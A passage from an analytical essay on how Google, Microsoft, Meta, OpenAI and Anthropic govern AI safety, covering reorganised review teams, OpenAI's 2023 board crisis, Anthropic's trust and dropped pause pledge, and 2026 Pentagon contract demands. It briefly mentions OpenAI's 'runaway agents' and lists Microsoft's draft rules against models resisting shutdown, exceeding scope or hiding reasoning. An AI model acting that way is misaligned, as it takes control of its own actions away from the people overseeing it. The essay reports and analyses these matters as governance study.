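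The paper came out anyway, and Google hired more people for such work. In 2021 it said it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* later reported that more than 200 people across the company worked full time on putting responsible practices into effect. But headcount is a poor measure of independence, because a company can add researchers while making it riskier for them to publish unwelcome results.

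### What Google's reviewers could stop

A separate team, Responsible Innovation, applied Google's AI Principles to products. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 with experts in ethics, human rights and user research, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains that reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or call for broader rework. Most projects got approval if their teams made the suggested changes.

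The reviewers led Google to restrict Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They saw that people could use it to make faked photographs of real individuals, violent images and pornography, so Google blocked it from generating people, even in early tests by its own staff. Tests also found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release the model to the public without further safeguards. LaMDA, the language model behind Google's early chatbot experiments, went through eleven reviews.

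Google turned away business for similar reasons. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit had refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, because it feared racial and gender bias, and that Google had blocked new emotion-reading features. These decisions are good evidence that a platform company's ethics reviews are not only for show. A small start-up might have found it much harder to give up the money.

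Google reported that employees who tested Imagen were disappointed that they couldn't make pictures of people, especially because competitors' models could. Under this pressure, researchers looked for a way to relax the ban. They generated 20,000 faces and found that an existing classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed staff to generate people as long as no face looked like a photograph. This was a careful way to loosen the rule, and the filter reduced the risk of fakes, but it didn't solve the problem of stereotypes, which had been one of the reasons for holding the model back.

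By early 2023, Google was rushing to release Bard, its chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. Members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready, and Bloomberg reported in April that Gennai had overruled them. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that those leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, the reviewers had enough information and time to object before release but lacked the authority to block it. If Gennai's account is right, the group that made the decision included people with a business interest in launching.

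The review process did change Bard in smaller ways. Testers found situations in which users might take it for a person, so Google limited how far it could refer to itself as human. The company more than doubled its reviews in 2023, to over 500, and reviewed all its generative AI projects. This wider coverage gave the reviewers more information about what the company was building, but at about two reviews every working day, they may have had less time for each.

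Google has not published how many of the 500 reviews changed a decision, the number Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether the process fixes hundreds of products before launch or approves them with a few comments.

### Moving the reviewers

Google reorganised its responsibility teams several times between 2022 and 2026, and presented each change as an improvement. In 2022 it moved its Responsible Innovation team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which works across the whole company. This probably made the team more independent, since a compliance office has no product to launch.

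The arrangement lasted less than two years. In early 2024 Gennai left suddenly and 90 percent of her team moved to Trust and Safety, a group within Google's global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees doubted that Google could still keep its commitment to develop AI responsibly. That March, Google laid off fewer than ten Trust and Safety employees while asking others to stand by over a weekend to deal with problematic outputs from Gemini, according to Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024). The layoffs were small, but staff who are fixing a released product have less time to examine the next one.

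In April 2024 Google moved other responsible-AI teams in the opposite direction, from Google Research into DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that the teams he had already sent to Trust and Safety would benefit from growing investment in testing there, and that both changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what. Researchers inside DeepMind could learn about a model while its developers were still training it, which gave them better information and more time to act, but they also became part of the organisation that had to finish the model.

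Pichai ended the same note by warning that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The company had just dismissed employees who protested against a cloud contract with Israel. An earlier staff protest had led Google to adopt its ban on weapons, though an employer can reasonably object to disruption at work.

In early September 2026, Google moved an "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message-board discussions. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Its members feared that they would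 see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and would no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. People inside the company also worried that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

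Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that Helen King, the DeepMind vice president in charge of the team, said its work would not change and it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said Google would still support publishing the team's research.

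There is a decent argument for moving this group out of DeepMind, and moving a team does not necessarily weaken it. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for building Gemini and for the products that need it, so a team inside his organisation tests the work of people under the same boss. Banks try to avoid this problem by keeping the staff who measure risk separate from the traders who take it. The 90 people could in principle be freer to criticise Gemini from outside DeepMind, and they could share methods with the reviewers who had moved to Trust and Safety two years earlier.

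But a bank's risk managers normally report to a chief risk officer with access to the board, and their department doesn't also lobby regulators, as global affairs does. If the team finds that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, its own division has an interest in how the finding sounds to governments deciding how to regulate Google. The move may have made the testers more independent of the developers but less so of the lobbyists.

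The effect on the team's access to information is easier to predict. If being near the models helped safety in 2024, as Pichai wrote, moving away from them should hurt it somewhat in 2026, and Google's explanation doesn't address this. King has promised access, and the team may well keep it, but people in another division have to know that a worrying result exists before they can ask for it, whereas colleagues in the same unit hear about it over lunch. The refused transfers support this concern, since some of the people who knew the work best thought DeepMind was the better place to do it. They could also have been protecting their status as researchers, and Google may have wanted to keep the team whole.

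Google's yearly update on AI responsibility (2026) describes automated adversarial testing, with human experts providing "critical oversight" for the company's most advanced systems. Experts can provide this oversight only if they learn about a problem early enough for somebody to fix it. Google could answer the critics by publishing how many days testers get with a model before its release, and how many releases change because of what they find, for the periods before and after September.

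### Microsoft's rule-writers and designers

Microsoft expanded the office that writes its AI rules but closed the team that helped designers follow them. The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, sets company-wide policy and reviews sensitive uses. The ethics and society team, which worked with product designers, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a vice president told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers.

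Former team members told Platformer that engineers often read the office's principles and did not know how to apply them. The team's job had been to show them how, and to write rules where none existed. While Microsoft prepared an image generator for its Bing search engine, the team warned that the tool could threaten artists' livelihoods and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without that block. The company said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

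Closing the team mainly meant that designers lost a specialist who could advise them while a product was still easy to change. A central office is more likely to see the product close to launch. But Microsoft reported that the total number of people working on responsible AI rose from nearly 350 in May 2023, 129 of them full time, to more than 400 a year later, over half of them full time. The closure of one team is therefore weak evidence that the company as a whole cared less about responsible AI.

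Microsoft's central rules also led it to announce in June 2022 that it would withdraw features that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face, and to restrict access to software that imitates voices. Company-wide rules have an advantage over a single careful team, because Microsoft could apply them to every customer of its cloud business at once. But these were side products, and executives lose far less by giving up an emotion detector than by delaying the models on which they have based the company's strategy.

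On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the unit led by DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited six weeks of public comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four constraints. Models must never:

- resist correction or shutdown;
- expand their scope without authorisation;
- adopt goals that nobody gave them;
- hide their reasoning from human auditors.

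If Microsoft can train its models to obey the code, auditors will have better information and operators will be able to stop a system that misbehaves. The comment period also let outsiders object before Microsoft settled the text, an opportunity Google did not offer when it removed its bans. But Microsoft decides what to do with the comments. The constraints apply to models and don't settle who can order a shutdown, or whether anyone can if Suleyman or Nadella objects. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the shutdown rule the right one for a machine, but they make the same complaint about Anthropic, which has a similar rule, so this gap has little to do with who owns the laboratory.

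Suleyman once proposed an ethical charter and outside overseers for DeepMind because he didn't want to rely on Google's goodwill. The draft code resembles the charter more than it resembles outside oversight.

### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules?

Meta went further in dissolving separate teams. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harm in new products. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had existed since 2019, and moved most of the members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company said the reassigned staff would continue to support responsible development across Meta.

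Working for managers who had products to deliver may have taught some of Meta's former reviewers more about unfinished products, but it took away their independence. Business Insider had reported that the old team had little autonomy and needed long negotiations before it could put its ideas into practice, so Meta did not remove a strong veto. Competition to release chatbots is a likely cause of the changes at both Microsoft and Meta. It also affected independent developers such as OpenAI, which dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024.

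In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of the company's privacy and risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve new features before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. The documents showed that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

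Automation could improve oversight if it handles hundreds of trivial cases and gives experts more time for hard ones. The benefit depends on who decides which cases are trivial. A product team describing its own feature has a reason to make it sound harmless, and may also miss a danger that an outsider would notice. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them, so at least some of the time saved did not go to hard cases.

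Human approval had not been a reliable protection either. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out rules for staff on what the company's chatbots could do. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

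The chatbot rules are hard to blame on a lack of information, because the reviewers approved a document that stated the permission. Meta had the lawyers and senior reviewers that defenders of large corporations point to, but it removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them. Perhaps nobody read the 200 pages closely, or perhaps several people did and assumed that somebody else had settled the question, which is easy to do when four groups sign the same document.

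Court documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta suggest that the company's safety staff also lacked authority. Reuters reported in January 2026 that, according to the filing, members of Meta's child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots and Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly and said the same records showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. If the state's account is correct, the staff saw the danger in time and told the right people, but Zuckerberg, who controls the votes that elect Meta's board, overruled them.

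In the same month, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. By then the company had faced months of questions from reporters, senators and state attorneys general.

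## Have the boards of independent developers held under pressure?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to overrule Sam Altman about anything, whereas nobody at Meta could overrule Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a different governance structure that has not yet faced a dispute of that size, though the company has already given up one of its main safety promises.

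### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors had a claim on profits up to a cap but no votes, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

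Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the removal minutes before the public did.

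People still disagree about whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts may be right, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them lack the information they need to judge any safety question, even if no particular model alarms them. In 2026, former directors repeated under oath that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). They were testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost.

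On the Monday after the dismissal, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman, and OpenAI's staff began signing a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

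### Why the legal right to dismiss him failed

A board that dismisses a chief executive needs staff to keep working under the next one. OpenAI's directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but they could not make employees work for either.

California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff could have moved to one almost immediately. A mass resignation is normally hard to organise because each person worries about being the only one to go. The letter largely removed that worry, since everyone could see how many others had signed. Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if Altman did not return.

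The OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to quit needed somewhere to go. If Altman had founded a start-up, he would have had to raise billions and wait for chips before anyone could train a frontier model. Microsoft could offer everyone who signed a job at matching pay. It owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and its licence to OpenAI's technology would have let the new team continue OpenAI's work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", referring to OpenAI.

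The directors could also threaten to let OpenAI collapse. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duty to benefit humanity, even if it would sound absurd for an ordinary business. If OpenAI had been building something dangerous, closing it might have been right. Microsoft's offer made the threat useless, because the same people would have built the same models on the same machines, with Altman reporting to Nadella. The directors were left to choose between letting Altman return and overseeing a company with almost no staff.

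Microsoft, a platform company, thus helped to defeat an independent board without buying the laboratory or casting a vote. Defenders of platform ownership can fairly cite the episode, because the board gave way when staff threatened to leave, as they would predict. But the threat was credible largely because Microsoft was ready to employ the staff, so critics of platform ownership see Microsoft as having weakened oversight at a company it did not control.

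It is less clear whether the board would have won without Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. Business Insider later reported that many employees hadn't wanted to work at Microsoft and had signed the letter mainly to get Altman back. If so, a more determined board might have refused their demand and found that many would stay. The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain themselves. A documented case against Altman might have kept some of the staff, and it would have given investors a reason to hesitate. Still, the directors could not know how many of the 700 would actually leave, and having even an unappealing offer made it much easier for employees to sign.

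### What OpenAI put in place afterwards

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable systems.

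Neither team could stop a release, so closing them did not remove a veto. The unfulfilled promise of computing power is more troubling, because it included a number and an attentive board could have checked every quarter whether the company was keeping it. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors who dismissed Altman had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since he stayed while they and many safety researchers left. That slightly overstates the effect of the dismissal, because some of those researchers might have left anyway, but power inside OpenAI clearly shifted towards Altman.

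OpenAI did build a narrower form of oversight. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. He left in September, when OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a launch. The company then spent more than a year negotiating a restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit. In October 2025 it removed the cap on investors' profits and turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. In return, the attorneys general obtained written commitments on safety. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release even when the model passes the company's risk thresholds. Fried and Idan Reiter explain on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters.

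The committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was in 2023. Staff have to choose a side when a board dismisses a popular chief executive, but few engineers would resign over a two-month delay to one model. The committee also has outside allies in the attorneys general, whose support Toner and McCauley did not have during the five-day dispute.

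The committee's independence is less convincing. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. But nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, according to Gioino, so the same people may have to protect a product launch and decide whether to stop it. Fried says Altman selected the current board himself. Fried considers its members as free to override investors as the directors of 2023 were, but doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. He also thinks it matters little that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He worries more that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the company's structure deters investors when it lists its shares.

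Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying that its proceedings are confidential. The best candidate since then is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented the delay as its own choice. Much of the industry was calling for a slower pace at the time, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Managers who know that a committee can stop them may hold back a release themselves, so the committee could have influenced the decision without voting on it. But there is no public example of the committee overruling management, so it has not yet passed Rosenbacke and colleagues' test.

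The committee also depends on the company noticing problems. In 2026, the right to halt releases did not help against OpenAI's runaway agents during the weeks before anyone at the company understood what the agents were doing.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. They focus on "guardians", people who can sacrifice investors' profit to a mission and whom investors cannot easily remove. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement, which is close to what DeepMind's founders wanted from Google, produced no public crisis for two decades.

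In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. According to Gioino, boycotts and lawsuits followed, pension funds in seven US states sold their holdings, and Unilever's share price fell by more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who impose large costs on investors can lose both their power and the cause they used it for.

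Three companies are a small sample, and the guardians at one of them, Anthropic, have not yet had a dispute with anyone. But the pattern was similar at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The directors had a clear legal right, but the people who controlled the money and the business had another way to get what they wanted, and using the right left the directors worse off than before.

Anthropic tried to avoid this by limiting its trustees' power from the start. Under the structure that Fried and Reiter studied in May 2026, a supermajority of stockholders could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and approves of it, reasoning that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will back down before a dispute becomes a disaster. The design is sensible for keeping a company intact but less reassuring for safety oversight, because Fried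 expects the trustees to give way in the hardest case, when nearly all the investors want to release a profitable model.

The public could not see exactly how shareholders could override the Trust. The pseudonymous writer loops read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the stock market listing for *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), and found no clause that let them do so. The mechanism therefore had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate did give the trustees advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that they could act through their directors first. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, likewise describes a trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed rules.

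The trustees also soon lost their majority on the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that their appointees first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. In May another of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. By early October the trustees had not replaced him, which left three of their directors and three others. According to loops, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months he could have won a vote on delaying a model against every director the Trust had chosen, if the other two sided with him. No such vote is on record, and the trustees could have regained their majority by filling the seat. Their leaving it open for so long suggests that they did not expect a fight.

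The November 2026 listing changed who can override whom. Public investors have little say because the co-founders' single share outvotes them. Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, its votes split the way the public's do, according to Lichtenberg. Employees have a separate class of shares that votes on only a few matters, and on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

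Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat its trustees by voting. Much the same groups defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but there the chief executive and his staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's arrangement has a real advantage, because the laboratory would survive the dispute and stay under its public benefit duties instead of moving to a corporation without them. However, the trustees can't permanently stop anything that the founders and staff both want. They are more useful if the two groups disagree, for example if employees think the founders are rushing a release.

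Anthropic tells investors in its securities filing that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees choose directors and give advice. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the Trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. Such a company doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the chief executive's sister and chairs the board. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust can elect most of the board, but using it has given a member of management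 more influence over the board.

Anthropic has also planned for a time when most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so no single election can replace all the directors. This would protect the company from a sudden takeover, including one by someone seeking to drop its safety rules, but it would equally protect complacent directors.

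### The promise to pause

No public dispute has tested the Trust's structure, but Anthropic's governance did face quieter pressure. In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's dangerous capabilities. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, and from October 2024 it said it might also lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

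Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while others raced ahead. His argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer pauses and the rest continue, the dangerous model arrives at about the same time, and the developer most worried about it has less money, fewer researchers and less influence over the rules. A pause by one company helps only if others follow or if that company's own model is the main source of danger.

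But all this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having competitors. Even with its exceptions, the commitment was valuable because it would normally bind the company when stopping was expensive. If a developer will pause only if its rivals do, its safety rule depends on the least careful of them. OpenAI had adopted an exception much like Anthropic's in April 2025, reserving the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

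Anthropic made the change twelve days after announcing $30 billion of new investment, so it was not short of money. That fits poorly with the claim, made by defenders of platform ownership, that young laboratories cut corners because a delay may bankrupt them. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared falling behind, and a rich parent company would not have removed that fear. Even Google merged its two laboratories because it was afraid of OpenAI.

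Under the old policy, the board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Trust. The Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks after the change, but no trustee or director objected in public. Perhaps they agreed with Kaplan. They may also have thought it was worth giving up the old promise for the regular risk reports, and outside reviews of some of them, that Anthropic promised in the new policy. The reports and reviews give overseers more information, but overseers lost the authority of a written rule they could cite when the chief executive wanted to continue.

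Anthropic's listing documents support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reads them to mean that the company will unilaterally allow outside evaluators to work inside it, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also finds that its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A director who wanted to stop that work on safety grounds would oppose the strategy on which Anthropic sold its shares. The public benefit duty would protect the director in court but would not secure enough votes to stop the work.

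### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a broad group of signatories. The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers pointed to the February decision on pausing.

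The signatories included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). People can dislike Anthropic whether they want AI to stop or to speed up, so the length of the list is better evidence of the company's unpopularity than of any one fault. Some signatories run AI companies of their own, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

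The charge that pledges were weakened is valid no matter who signed it, since anyone can compare the 2023 and 2026 policies. But "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan defended it in a national magazine. The word fits Google much better, since Google said nothing about the bans it deleted in 2025.

Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. This argument can justify building frontier models, but it doesn't establish when Anthropic would stop or who could make it stop, and the February change made both questions harder to answer. The statement did not visibly hurt the listing. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial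 share sale ever. Investors who buy shares with so little voting power have mostly already decided to trust the founders.

### What platform companies can do without votes

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, and Amazon and Google have none at Anthropic now. Voting rights are therefore a poor guide to how much a platform company can affect an independent developer.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined the contracts using documents that the agency had required Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide. They published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). By then Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, and each was also building its own AI models. The staff found that the investors had obtained shares of revenue, consultation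 rights, some control rights and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, so much of the money went back to the investor. The partnerships could also give the investors sensitive technical and business information.

The staff studied competition, not safety, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their findings can support either side on oversight. An investor with a right to be consulted learns about a developer's plans early, and a cautious one could ask difficult questions that the developer's own directors had missed. But the investor sells computing power to the developer and often sells the developer's models to its own customers, so it earns more when the developer trains and releases more. The contracts that the staff described give it no reason to prefer delay.

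The sums have grown much larger since then. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash in hand before the listing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing fast, which it expects to do by releasing better models. A board could still delay a single model, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. A pause of a year or two would be far harder, because the company would still have to make its payments while losing customers to competitors.

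Both developers now buy computing power from several suppliers, which makes them less dependent on any one company than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023. If Amazon threatened to cut off Anthropic's supply over a safety decision, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google. But each additional partner is another company that knows the developer's technology, has the chips to run a frontier laboratory and would gladly hire its staff. A board that dismissed its chief executive today would have to worry that several companies, rather than one, might offer jobs to the executive and staff.

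No supplier has publicly tried to use this position to change a safety decision at either company. Microsoft wasn't trying to do so in 2023. Nadella wanted to protect an investment and keep the people his products depended on. Hiring them was the obvious way to do both, and the board lost its authority as a side effect.

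## Who refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and why?

The strongest outside pressure on an AI developer in 2026 came from a customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered that all its contracts to buy AI must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions and lost the business. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, all signed. This episode is the closest available to a controlled comparison of platform companies with independent developers, because one customer asked both to accept nearly the same clause within a few months.

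The comparison shows whether a company keeps its limits on use under pressure. The Pentagon's clause did not cover testing models for dangerous abilities, so the comparison gives little evidence of how carefully a company does that testing. Most of the companies also signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so their decisions were not independent.

### The demand and the answers

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court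 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

As part of his argument, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

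| Company | Demand | Penalty threatened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Remove all limits on use, from autumn 2025; final deadline 27 February 2026 | Supply-chain-risk label and exclusion from federal work, or compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Refused on 26 February; banned the next day |
| xAI | "Any lawful use" | None known beyond losing the work | Signed in February |
| OpenAI | "Any lawful use" | None known beyond losing the work | Signed on 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic; later amended |
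| Google | "Any lawful use" | None known beyond losing the work | Signed; the press reported the deal on 27 April |
| Microsoft and Amazon | "Any lawful use" | None known beyond losing the work | Signed by May |

The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. Platformer pointed out that no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI, so a promise to stay within the law permits almost anything. Chatham House, a British think tank, observed in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) that companies and officials were settling such questions in contract negotiations instead of legislatures. The exact wording of each contract therefore matters a good deal.

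### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI said that its contract protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, and it published extracts. The passage on weapons forbids the Pentagon to let the model direct autonomous weapons where law or the department's own policy requires human control. This promise is binding but adds little, because the Pentagon writes the policy, which requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that the contract locks in the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it.

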